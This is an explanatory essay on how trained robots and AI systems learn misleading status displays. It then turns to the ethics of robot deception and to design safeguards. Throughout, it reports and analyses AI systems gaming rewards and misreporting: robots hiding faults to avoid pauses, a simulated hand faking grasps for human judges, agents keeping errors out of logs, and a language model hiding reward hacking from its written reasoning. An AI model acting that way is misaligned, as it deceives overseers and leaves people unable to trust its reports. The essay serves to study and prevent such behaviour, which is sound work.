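Suppose one network controls a robot's wheels and its lamp, and its trainers reward it only for deliveries. In a common training method, the robot tries slightly different outputs, and the software makes those that came before a high reward more likely. The lamp has no effect on deliveries, so on average the training favours neither colour. But each successful delivery still reinforces whichever colour the lamp was showing, and these chance effects can add up until the lamp is stuck on one colour. Because the wheels and the lamp share much of the network, a change that improves the steering may also alter the lamp.

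A lamp that follows a fixed rule can lose its meaning too. Suppose an engineer finds a number inside the network that rises when the robot is about to drop something, and wires a red lamp to it. If the company retrains the robot on new objects, the lamp would still display the number accurately, but the number may now represent something else, such as the weight of the load.

A recent experiment shows that rewarding robots for a task may do little to make their signals informative. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, simulated pairs of small wheeled robots called e-pucks, which had to find a patch of food that they could detect only by driving over it. Each robot could send a one-bit signal, and its partner could detect the signal's strength and the direction it came from. The robots' controllers evolved over 150 generations. They were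 scored on the share of time the two robots spent on the food, with no points for signalling.

Both robots had the same controller and the same score, so neither could gain by misleading the other. Yet across three independent runs in a small arena, the signal came to refer to the food in one, became a permanent beacon in another, and went unused in the third. All three pairs performed about equally well. A permanent beacon shows a robot where its partner is, but like a lamp that is always green, it can't show whether anything has changed.

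When Montes-Gonzalez gave the robots a compass that pointed to the food, they stopped using the signal. In a larger arena without a compass, robots clearly did better with the informative signal than by searching alone. A signal therefore seems to become informative when the robots need the information and can't get it another way.

This evidence is thin, with three runs in each arena and only one with the compass. Each run also started from random controllers, so the compass result shows that a useless signal may never develop, but leaves open whether an established one would decay. Still, it suggests that when a robot can do its job without human help, rewarding it for finishing the job won't favor an informative status lamp, because the robot already has access to its own state.

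### An incentive to show green

Suppose the robot's software has registered that it is in trouble, perhaps because its grip on a tray is poor. If it shows red, a supervisor pauses it and fixes the grip, and the delay reduces the robot's reward for the job to 0.6. If it shows green, nobody intervenes. It then finishes the job 70% of the time, for a reward of 1. Let c be the number of points it loses when it fails. The average reward for showing green is

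0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × c

| Cost of a failure, c | Average reward for green | Reward for red | Colour that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Green |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.60 | Green |
| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Neither |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Red |

If there is no penalty for failure, the robot learns to show green because green earns more points. Red earns more once the penalty exceeds a third of a point per failure.

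To see how the robot would learn this, suppose that it starts by showing red in a fraction q of the cases where it is in trouble. Its average reward in those cases is

0.6q + (0.7 − 0.3c)(1 − q)

As q rises, this changes at a rate of 0.3c − 0.1. When c = 0, the rate is negative, so training gradually reduces q until the robot hardly ever shows red. The software only has to try both colours often enough for the difference of 0.1 to stand out from chance, which would take roughly 85 attempts with green. It doesn't need any representation of the supervisor or of honesty.

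A robot can learn to show one thing and do another even if no reward is tied to its status lamp. A reward for finished jobs is enough if pausing slows the robot down. A company could create the same pressure without any learning inside the robot, by testing several versions of its software and keeping the one that needs the fewest interventions. That might be a version that detects fewer of its own faults.

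The supervisor would find the change hard to notice. Suppose the robot is in trouble on 10% of jobs and always succeeds on the rest. While the lamp is accurate, every job with a green light succeeds. Once training has stopped the robot from showing red, the light is green on every job, and 97% of jobs still succeed. The robot also appears to have fewer problems than before.

The cost that makes red worthwhile depends on how well the robot copes with trouble. If it succeeds with probability p after showing green, and red pays r, the two colours pay the same when

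c = (p − r) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.7 this is one third. It rises to 1 if the robot improves enough to get through trouble 80% of the time, and to 3 at 90%. A penalty that kept the lamp accurate in one version of the robot may therefore be too small for a more capable one.

Showing green could still be the better choice for everyone if failures really do little harm. The problem arises when they harm people more than the robot's reward reflects. Suppose the 90% robot carries medicines, and each failure loses the hospital 5 points but takes only 1 from the robot's reward. To the hospital, showing green is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, less than the 0.6 for showing red, but under the robot's reward it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

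### What signalling theory adds

Biologists and economists have theories about when signals stay honest, and this example shows all the main conditions. The simplest is common interest. If the robot's reward counts all the harm a failure does to the hospital, the robot in this example scores best by showing red whenever the hospital would want it to.

When the sender and receiver of a signal have conflicting interests, the effort or risk of sending it can keep it honest. The standard biological example is the gazelle that leaps high into the air when it sees a predator, since a weak or sick gazelle can't leap as well. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies this idea to AI companies and recommends looking for signals that are difficult or impossible to send unless they are true. If a signal is easy to fake, adding a burden can help, as long as it isn't too heavy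 for honest signallers.

The lamp example shows why that limit matters. Suppose a healthy robot succeeds 99% of the time, so its average reward for showing green is 0.99 − 0.01c, where c is the penalty for failure. This is more than the 0.6 for red as long as c is below 39. If c is between one third and 39, a healthy robot does best by showing green and a troubled robot by showing red, so the colour distinguishes them. The penalty lowers a troubled robot's average reward for green 30 times as much, because it fails 30 times as often. If c is above 39, even a healthy robot does better by showing red, so the lamp would be red all the time and supervisors would soon ignore it.

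Inspecting the robot's records is another way to penalize false signals. Suppose failure carries no penalty, but an inspector checks the records after a fraction d of jobs and deducts f points if the robot showed green when its software had registered trouble. When the robot is in trouble, showing red then earns it more points on average if d × f is more than 0.1. If the inspector checks one job in 20, the penalty has to be more than 2 points, and if one in 100, more than 10. Unlike a penalty for failure, this one also applies when the robot was in trouble but still finished the job.

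*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* adds that some of these results depend on the same parties meeting repeatedly. A supervisor who works with one robot for a year can learn to discount its green light, but a hospital visitor who passes it once has to rely on someone else having checked whether the light is accurate.

### Shared goals can still produce false signals

Even when a robot and a person have the same goal, the robot's signals may not be true, because the best signal also depends on how the person responds to it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that enters a series of buildings ahead of a human teammate, scans each for threats and recommends whether to wear protective gear. The gear is heavy and slow to put on, but going without it is dangerous if there is a threat. The robot's reward depends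 on the time the team spends and the harm to the person, so the robot and the person have the same goal.

In one version of the simulation, a person who doesn't trust the robot ignores it and decides alone. In the other, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends with a probability of 1 minus their trust. Suppose trust has fallen to 0.2 and the scan strongly suggests a threat. The person will wear the protective gear 20% of the time if the robot recommends it and 80% of the time if the robot recommends going without, so the false recommendation protects them more often.

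Guo and colleagues found that a robot planning only for the mission reward would exploit a person's tendency to do the opposite of what it recommended, and would even lower the person's trust to make this more effective. They corrected this by adding a reward for gaining trust, which was largest at the early sites, and report that the change didn't significantly reduce the team's performance. No people took part in the study, and it is doubtful that many would reliably do the opposite of what a robot recommends when their safety depends on it.

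The robot in that simulation calculated its strategy from a model of the person. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes a similar result with a learned strategy. When the reward left out trust, a robot policy trained on data from a simulated game of cheating learned to use reverse psychology to maximise the team's performance. This is close to a robot learning to mislead its own partner, though the partner was a computer model.

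A robot may also score better by revealing nothing. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023) considers a human and a robot that have the same objective, where the human is unsure of the robot's internal state. It shows mathematically that the best robot sometimes chooses actions that hide this state, particularly if they will work together only briefly or the person is slow to learn from its movements. In short interactions, people got higher rewards with these opaque robots and rated them about as highly as transparent ones. This makes sense if explaining takes time. A robot that swings its arm wide to show which cup it is reaching for loses time immediately, and its partner may not have time to use the information.

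### How simulated robots learned to stop signalling food

These calculations don't show that a population of learners would find a misleading signal. The best-known demonstration comes from evolved robots. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated wheeled robots, each with a ring of blue light around its body and a 360-degree camera. They placed groups of ten in a square arena, three metres on each side, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one.

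The food and poison sources gave off the same red light. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath and sensing its colour. It gained a point for every moment at the food and lost one for every moment at the poison. Robots could use the blue light without penalty, and it had no preset meaning.

Each robot had a simple controller with 33 numerical weights connecting 11 sensor inputs to three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the light. The weights started out random. After each generation, the program took the best 200 of the 1,000 robots, mixed and mutated their weights, and sorted the offspring randomly into 100 new groups. The researchers ran this for 500 generations and repeated the process 20 times.

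In the first version of the experiment, the robots flashed their blue lights at random. The flashes still soon revealed where the food was, because robots that had found it stayed there, so more of the flashes came from that part of the arena. The robots therefore evolved to approach blue light.

To measure how much the light gave away, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by how much blue light they contained. They then recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. If those proportions are p₁ to p₄, the information is

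I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

I is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if the light always shows exactly where the food is.

In the main experiment, the robots' use of the light could also evolve. Information rose at first, as before, and peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. It would have that value if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. But a robot that lit up beside the food attracted other robots, only eight of the ten could feed at once, and some pushed others away. Robots that stayed dark at the food therefore scored better and left more offspring.

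Information fell steeply between generations 16 and 46. From generation 52 onwards, the robots were consistently less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near the food.

The light never became completely uninformative, however, and the robots were still slightly attracted to it after 500 generations. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. When the light is informative, other robots follow it, so lighting up at the food puts a robot at a large disadvantage and selection quickly removes the behavior. As the light becomes less informative, robots that follow it gain less, and the attraction fades. Lighting up at the food then does a robot little harm because few others come. Mutations keep producing robots that do it, and selection is now too weak to remove them all.

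This also explains why the robots ended up so varied. Once selection on a signal is weak, chance has a larger effect on it, so the variation came partly from drift. In the last ten generations, 11.2% of the robots lit up more than half the time they were at the food. About a third moved away from blue light, while about another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

The evidence for the loop is reasonable but not overwhelming. The pressure to stop signalling was stronger when robots were more attracted to the light, as the explanation requires, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. The researchers also cut the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250. The robots then lit up at the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, which fits the explanation. But their lights didn't become less informative, because the robots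 had also become better at finding food, and the larger number gathered there made up for each one flashing less.

### Relatives, teams and rivals

Whether such a light becomes informative or misleading depends on who gains from the response. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues had already tested this with almost the same arena and robots in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007). They varied whether the ten robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether the program chose parents from the best individuals or from the best colonies. They also ran every version with the blue lights disabled for comparison.

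| Robots in the colony | How the program chose parents | What the lights did to performance | Where the robots lit up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Raised it | Near the food or near the poison |
| Identical | Best individuals | Raised it | Near the food or near the poison |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Raised it | Near the food or near the poison |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Lowered it | Away from the food |

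The robots evolved informative light signals if they were genetically identical to their neighbours or if their colony was selected as a group. A robot that helps an identical neighbour helps copies of its own controller to spread. Under group selection, a robot benefits when its neighbours eat, even if they are unrelated. Only the unrelated robots that competed as individuals evolved misleading signals, and their colonies would have done better without lights.

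The misleading light worked because robots kept following it. In 17 of the 20 runs, they were still attracted to blue light after 500 generations, although it now tended to come from places without food. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction evolved early on, when random flashes showed where the food was, and that the robots later exploited it. The attraction declined over the last 200 generations, as would be expected if the light was no longer useful. The pedestrians in Leeds who stepped out at a false signal had also learned from earlier true ones.

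Even the informative lights differed in meaning from run to run. Among identical robots selected by colony, the light came to mean food in 12 runs and poison in eight. The food signal led to a higher average score, 260 against 197, but no run in this group switched signals during the last 200 generations. A population can get stuck with the worse signal once all its robots understand it, because a robot that changed only its signal would mislead its neighbours, and one that changed only its response would misread them.

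The evolved controllers also produced the same behavior in real robots as in simulation. But these experiments don't show that robots naturally learn to deceive people, because the observers were competitors for a limited supply of food, not users. A nurse doesn't compete with a delivery robot for what is on its tray, and nobody sells robots that benefit at their owners' expense.

The experiments are relevant to status displays because the signal changed only through what other robots did when they saw it. The program never rewarded or punished a light directly. A supervisor who pauses a robot whenever its light turns red has the same kind of effect on its reward. If the robot's score counts the lost time but not the accident that the pause prevented, the supervisor will affect training much as a rival would, even though the two aren't competing.

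### Looking like a grasp

Sometimes a robot's reward comes entirely from an observer's reactions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, for tasks whose goals are hard to write down. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. The software models what the person seems to reward, trains the robot to score well on that model, and requests more comparisons where the model is least certain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

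The method went wrong when the task was to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp in the flat image. The judges approved, and the robot received the same reward as it would have for a real grasp. Holding the hand there was presumably also easier to learn.

The misleading display in this case was the robot's own posture, rather than a lamp or message. Its movement led people to a false conclusion, as planned deceptive motion does, but no engineer had written a formula for misleading them. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the image, which helped the judges estimate depth. The robot could no longer earn approval with the same trick, but the learning method was unchanged, and the fix didn't rule out other tricks that the lines wouldn't reveal.

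*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the general problem of training a system on the judgements of people who see only part of what happened. In its examples, a software agent must install two packages, and the human judge sees only a log of the output. Such training can lead to "deceptive inflation", in which the agent makes people overestimate how well it did, for example by keeping errors out of the log. It can also lead to "overjustification", in which the agent does worse work in order to look better. For example, if the judge is very sceptical, the agent may produce a long, detailed log that the judge would rather not read, because a short one would arouse suspicion.

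If people rate a home robot on how its work looks from the sofa, it could learn to load the dishwasher neatly at the front and badly at the back. It could also learn to hold up every plate for inspection, which would reassure its owner but waste time. The analysis shows that an agent can appear better than it is or perform worse than it needs to, and that making the judge more suspicious doesn't fix both problems.

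### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

Written plans are vulnerable in the same way if training rewards or punishes their content. Google published an example when it released its language model Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Dragan is the roboticist who worked out the mathematics of legible and deceptive motion.

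Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that Google says was "not part of any production model". During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its answers that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

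A sentence in which the model admits to a shortcut is like the lamp showing red, and the penalty lowers the model's reward for showing it. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving out the sentence. If it gives up the shortcut, it loses whatever reward the shortcut brings, but it may lose nothing by leaving out the sentence.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, then roughly every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. That fall is much smaller than the 61% drop in wording, so the model may also have begun to mention its shortcuts more briefly, or in words that the count missed. Either way, a developer who tracked only the wording would have wrongly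 concluded that the problem was shrinking.

The reasoning was still of some use, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of training. Google also had a comparable run without the "thought visibility", presumably so that the reasoning no longer affected the reward, and the amount of hacking-related wording in that run stayed roughly constant. This comparison matters because the wording could have changed for many other reasons during training. This is only one pair of runs, but the result is what one would expect from the incentive, and Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

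Another language-model experiment suggests that reasoning can become misleading even if the model isn't penalized for admitting what it is doing. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Some runs included a KL penalty, which is commonly used to discourage a model from writing things its original version would have been unlikely to write. In those runs, the model learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

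A likely explanation is that the original model would often have written about solving problems but rarely about cheating. The KL penalty then keeps the reasoning close to its old form, while the reward for a high score changes the answer. If so, the result falls between drift and incentive, because the model avoids a penalty by writing honest-sounding text, even though no observer has reacted to that text.

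Robot developers could easily repeat either mistake. A company might penalise plans that mention a collision, hoping for safer movement, and the robot might learn to leave collisions out of its plans without moving more safely. The company might also train a robot to keep writing plans like human-written examples, while a separate reward for speed changes how its arm moves. The plans would stay readable but no longer describe how the robot moves.

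### Has any deployed robot learned to do this?

There appears to be no published case of a deployed robot that learned to give people a misleading status display. The simulated hand and the game in *ToP-ToM* come closest because the misleading behaviour was learned in both, but neither involved a deployed robot. Floreano and colleagues' robots were real, but they were laboratory machines that used their lights to signal to one another rather than to people.

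One reason for the absence is that most robots on sale can't learn a false signal. Their lamps follow rules written by engineers, and further training of the robot's movements doesn't change those rules. Some newer signals are also outside the learner's control. *Grounding Insight* (2026) proposes an "Insight" signal that shows human teachers when a learning robot has had an "Aha!" moment. A formula computes the signal from the robot's temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the reward its software predicted and what it then found. The robot can't learn to switch this signal on directly, though it could learn to do so with a lamp that its own network controls.

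Newer robots that write their own plans are more at risk of learning to show one thing and do another. Researchers have found only weak links between stated plans and actions in several of these robots, but they tested finished models, so the results don't show whether training weakened the links or never made them strong. To find out, a developer could save copies of a model throughout its training, replace the plans each copy writes with different ones, and measure how closely its actions follow the replacements. If the robot became more successful while its plans had less influence on its actions, that would show that the link had weakened during training. Comparing training runs with and without a penalty on the text, as Google did, would then help to show whether an incentive was responsible.

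An outsider could hardly carry out either test, because both require the saved models and the details of the reward. Companies that have these may be reluctant to publish an embarrassing result, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. The most likely place to find one would be a fleet of robots that learn from their daily work, control their own status messages and lose reward whenever a person steps in.

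## When is a misleading display a deception?

A robot that shows a green light when something is wrong misleads people, whether an engineer planned the false signal, training produced it or a loose wire caused it. Writers on robot ethics disagree about which of these cases are deceptions. Some consider whether the false signal had a purpose, while others consider only what the person ends up believing. The choice between these views affects which displays designers should avoid and whom people can hold responsible for a false one.

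### Danaher's three kinds

Danaher (2020) argues in *Robot Betrayal* that a robot deceives people if it uses a signal in a way that breaks their normal expectations and this serves some further purpose. The purpose may be the robot's own or someone else's, such as the manufacturer's.

John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception by what the signal is about. In "external state deception", the robot gives a false signal about the world, as when a medical robot exaggerates a patient's illness to sell treatment. In "superficial state deception", it signals a capacity or internal state that it lacks, such as affection. In "hidden state deception", it conceals a capacity or internal state that it has, as when a robot turns its eyes away from someone while recording them with a concealed camera.

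Danaher thinks a robot's lies about the world raise no special problem, because the rules that apply to people should apply to robots too. He also denies that a robot's display of affection is usually deceptive. He bases this on what he calls "ethical behaviourism", the view that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's feelings. His partner can't look inside his mind, so she has to judge his affection by what he does. He argues that a robot's lack of a brain or living tissue shouldn't outweigh consistent behaviour. He doesn't claim that feelings are nothing more than behaviour, but he thinks a robot's display of affection is deceptive only if the rest of its behaviour contradicts it.

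Concealment is more serious because it can amount to betrayal. Danaher borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between "thin" relations, such as buying something from a shop, and "thick" ones, such as friendship, which bring duties of loyalty. Betrayal gives someone a good reason to rethink what a thick relation meant. A companion robot would betray its owner if it won their trust and secretly recorded them for a company. Danaher allows that constantly giving bad advice might also be a betrayal. A robot barista probably has only thin relations with its customers, so it could deceive them without betraying them.

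Danaher points out that this argument depends on his defence of emotional displays. If friendship with a robot were fake from the start, there would be no thick relation to betray.

### A smile, a camera light and a confidence lamp

A receptionist robot might play a stored smile whenever its camera detects a face. On Danaher's account, the smile is deceptive if the robot also steers visitors towards services they don't need, because its behaviour is then inconsistent. If the robot smiles but can't do much to help, its friendliness is only incomplete. The robot's lack of feeling doesn't by itself make the smile deceptive. The test is reasonable, but a visitor who spends thirty seconds at the desk sees too little to apply it.

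A false "camera off" light is a clear case of hidden state deception if the manufacturer keeps the camera running to collect data. It may also betray an owner who has formed a thick relation with the robot after living with it for a year, but not a guest who arrived that evening and has no such relation. Yet the guest loses just as much privacy, and never agreed to live with the robot. Betrayal may explain why the owner feels especially hurt, but it can't be the main reason the deception is wrong.

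The confidence lamp is harder to classify. Suppose it shows 90% when the robot's software has calculated 40%. The lamp signals confidence that the robot lacks, which is superficial state deception, but it also hides the lower figure. The camera light fits both descriptions too, since it signals that the camera is off and hides that it is on. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025), a systematic review of experiments on robot deception, reports a similar objection by Sætra, who argues that people infer hidden states from superficial ones and that both kinds of deception can be betrayals. The review therefore combines the two.

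Danaher's defence of emotional displays doesn't cover the confidence lamp. It relies on behaviour being the best available evidence, but an engineer can read the robot's confidence directly from its software. The lamp is plainly dishonest when judged against the robot's own information. It also fails Danaher's consistency test if the robot succeeds on far fewer than 90% of the jobs for which the lamp shows 90%, though someone would have to watch many jobs to notice.

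A warehouse worker presumably has little relationship with the robot, so a misleading lamp wouldn't count as a betrayal even if it caused an injury. Danaher's categories are therefore of little use for judging how dangerous a false status display is. The danger depends more on what people do because they believe the display.

### Do people see through emotional displays?

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception doesn't require an intention to deceive. A moth's camouflage deceives birds although nobody planned it. Some care homes give baby dolls to people with dementia as therapy, and many of these people come to believe the doll is a real baby, although the toymakers didn't intend this. They try to feed it, and may even give up their own bed for it. By the same reasoning, a robot deceives people if its appearance and behaviour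 lead them to believe it cares about them, whatever its designers wanted.

Sharkey and Sharkey object to such deception only when its effects are harmful. They accept that robot pets such as Paro, a furry seal, can improve vulnerable people's well-being. But lonely people might neglect their friends for a robot, or relatives might visit less because the robot seems to be enough company. Children might confide in a toy that passes on what they say. Schools or care homes might overestimate a robot's understanding and let it make decisions about people that it can't make well.

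Sharkey and Sharkey disagree with Danaher mainly about whether the belief that a robot cares is false. They assume that current robots have no feelings, while he says that people should judge by behaviour. For a simple robot, Sharkey and Sharkey have the better argument, because an engineer can inspect the program and find that the smile depends only on detecting a face. Danaher's view is more plausible for a robot whose software nobody can interpret.

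Another reply is that people are not fooled, even though robots feel nothing. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions such machines create to stage magic, which an audience can enjoy while knowing it is a trick. Sharkey and Sharkey agree that this can happen when people know something about robotics, but think it is less likely with young children or older people who have cognitive impairments.

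An illusion may still influence people who see through it. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* uses the term "partial deception" for cases in which people know they are dealing with a machine but still respond to it emotionally, for example by hesitating to hurt it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about attachment, noting that people form relationships with film characters they know don't exist.

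An experiment by Winkle and others (2021), summarised by Esposito and colleagues, suggests that both sides are partly right. Some participants exercised with a robot that said it was pleased to work with them or claimed to share their preferences, while others had a socially neutral one. Most thought their robot was not deceptive, or that its deception was acceptable, often because it was obviously a machine. But people did more repetitions with the robots that talked like a person. The extra exercise may be good for their health, but a company could use the same influence to sell them things.

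Asking people whether they feel deceived can't settle whether a robot's display deceives them. A better experiment would ask them to predict what the robot will do, such as whether a smiling robot would smile just as warmly at a mannequin. People who aren't fooled by the smile should predict that it would. The researchers could then tell half the participants what triggers the smile, and compare how much each group confides in the robot or spends on its recommendations. If the explanation changed people's behaviour, they had probably been relying on a false belief. If everyone predicted the smile correctly but still confided more than people who met an unsmiling robot, the smile would be influencing people who weren't fooled by it.

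The experiment would need to include the people most likely to be misled, and averaging the results could hide the effect on them. In a 2021 study of 14 older adults, also covered by the review, most participants formed little attachment to a robot that displayed emotions, but a few were strongly attached throughout. Some harms would be impossible to test ethically. Sharkey and Sharkey note that an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers restrict children to robot companions to study the effects.

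### How people judge the three kinds

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested how members of the public judge Danaher's three kinds of deception. Their results cover 498 people recruited online, each of whom read one of three written scenarios:

- **External state:** A care robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon. He died about three years ago.
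- **Hidden state:** A cleaning robot in a rented holiday house records video without the guest's knowledge.
- **Superficial state:** A robot in a shop helps a worker to carry a couch and says that it will be sore the next day. She tells it to stop and gets another worker to take over.

Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said whether the behaviour was deceptive:

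| Scenario | Approval | Deceptiveness | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External state | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| Hidden state | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| Superficial state | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% | 22% | 23% |

People considered the lie to Maria and the robot's complaint about equally deceptive, but approved only of the lie. When Rosero and colleagues asked people how they would justify the robot's behaviour, 58% gave one of the common reasons for the lie, such as sparing Maria distress. Only 24% gave a common reason for the secret recording, and 36% said it couldn't be justified.

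People strongly disapproved of the recording, which fits Danaher's view that concealment is the worst kind of deception. Rosero and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the recording as a betrayal. But the guest had only just met the robot, so people evidently object to secret filming even when the relationship is thin by Danaher's standard.

The ranking may also reflect the particular scenarios, since each kind of deception appeared in only one, and they differed in who benefited and who was harmed. The lie was meant to spare Maria pain, while the complaint left another worker with the robot's job. People would probably have judged an external lie much more harshly if it had come from Danaher's medical robot. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing several scenarios for each kind of deception.

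The survey also can't show whether people recognise emotional displays as false on their own, because participants read that the robot could not have feelings. It does show that many people call a display of pain deceptive once they know it is false. This counts against the idea that the public regards such displays as harmless pretence, at least when they affect who does the work.

Esposito and colleagues found only 16 experiments in which a robot deceived the participants themselves. These had 2,663 participants in total, 1,565 of them from a single study. Trust usually fell when people discovered the deception, although cheating and misleading movements often made games more engaging. In one study, people accepted deception slightly more readily when asked about a specific setting, such as search and rescue, than when asked about robots in general. The workshop *Towards Ethical Deception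 (TED) in HRI* (2026) invited work on deceptive robot behaviour that respects people's autonomy and well-being.

### How human does the robot claim to be?

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, propose grading robots by how far they present themselves as human:

| Level | What the robot claims | When it might be acceptable |
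|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | Cleaning, delivery and rescue robots |
| 1 | Human features, with reminders that it is a machine | Most uses |
| 2 | Aims of its own, without correcting people who take this literally | Only for a strong reason, such as helping children learn |
| 3 | Feelings, desires or a lasting self | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

A plain robot vacuum cleaner is at Level 0. If it says "I love to vacuum!", it moves up to Level 3. If it then adds that it is a robot and can't really love anything, it drops to Level 1. Babel and colleagues want users to give explicit consent at every level, through a conversation about the risks rather than a clause in a user agreement.

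The proposal gives designers a practical reason to cut a line like "I love to vacuum!" if the robot works just as well without it. But Level 1 depends on reminders working. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that reminders would stop people becoming attached to a robot, and the exercise study suggests that people can respond to friendly talk even when they know it comes from a machine.

The levels are also a poor guide to status displays, because they measure how human a robot claims to be, not whether its signals are accurate. A vacuum cleaner with a false "camera off" light would be at Level 0, while one that truthfully reports a blocked brush but adds that it feels sad would be at a higher level. A buyer would need to know both the robot's level and whether its lights are accurate.

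### Who answers for a false display that nobody designed?

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot has learned to show green when it is in trouble, because showing red leads to a pause and reduces its reward. Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, but here the hospital and the manufacturer may both have wanted an accurate light.

The false lamp could still count as deception under Danaher's definition, because it serves the robot's goal of a higher score, and he allows that even a simple algorithm has a goal in this minimal sense. If the lamp had merely drifted during training, it would be an error because it would serve no purpose. Sharkey and Sharkey would call both lamps deceptive if they gave a nurse a false belief. Both lamps put the nurse in equal danger, so responsibility shouldn't depend on which definition is right.

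Sharkey and Sharkey argue that the robot itself cannot be responsible. Robots in Floreano and colleagues' experiments evolved misleading light signals, but Sharkey and Sharkey point out that people chose the robots' situation and how to score them. They hold developers, programmers and sellers partly responsible for a harmful deception that they should have foreseen. A manufacturer that lets a robot control its own status lamp and penalises it for pauses can hardly call a false green light unforeseeable, since researchers have published examples of similar behaviour for years.

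"Should have foreseen" is a better standard than "knew", because under "knew" manufacturers could avoid responsibility by not testing their lamps. Sharkey and Sharkey go further and would prohibit sensitive uses, such as the care of children or vulnerable older people, until the manufacturer provided convincing evidence of benefit, much as drug companies must for medicines. This could delay some useful robots, but it makes the company that can inspect and change the software pay for testing.

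Operators, as well as developers, can make a robot's display misleading. A hospital might switch off a warning light that staff find annoying, or keep using a robot after nurses have reported that its lamp is wrong. Esposito and colleagues' view that only the developers of social robots are responsible for the consequences of robot deception is therefore too narrow. In Rosero and colleagues' holiday-house scenario, 111 of 161 participants said that the owner or manager had also engaged in deception, while only 16 named the programmer or creator.

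In the other two scenarios, at least three quarters of participants named nobody besides the robot. This doesn't show that they would excuse the manufacturer, because they were asked who else had been deceptive, not who was responsible. But people may also fail to blame anyone for a false display because they take it for a fault. Esposito and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which researchers programmed a robot to cheat at rock-paper-scissors, either by changing its hand gesture or by announcing the wrong result. People who saw it change its gesture usually thought it had cheated on purpose, whereas those who heard it announce the wrong result more often put this down to a mistake.

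Sometimes nobody deserves blame, as when a lamp fails in a way that careful testing could not have revealed and the hospital had no reason to suspect. Someone still has to repair it and warn the people who rely on it, and the manufacturer is best placed to do this if other robots have the same software. Once a nurse has reported the fault, the hospital can no longer call it unforeseen, and it is responsible for the consequences if it keeps using the robot with the same lamp.

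## What would tie a display to the state it reports?

To stop a lamp from showing green when something is wrong, engineers can wire it to a physical quantity, check the result with a separate sensor, make it warn when data stop arriving, keep it out of training, or cause faults on purpose to see whether it changes. Each method misses some failures, so a robot that works near people needs several.

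### Wires, sensors and missing messages

A lamp wired across the power supply to a robot's motors lights whenever the motors have power, much as some laptop camera lights follow the camera's supply. No program controls the lamp, so a crash can't leave it showing an old state, and neither a hacker nor a training run can turn it off while the motors have power. The bulb can still fail, but the larger drawback is that few useful states can be read from a single wire. Motor power doesn't show whether the robot is about to move, and an arm without power may still sag onto somebody's hand.

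A separate sensor can measure whether a command worked, which the valve light at Three Mile Island did not show. For example, a light beam between a gripper's fingers can detect whether they are holding anything. This reveals jammed fingers and failed motors, but only if the new sensor doesn't fail together with the old one.

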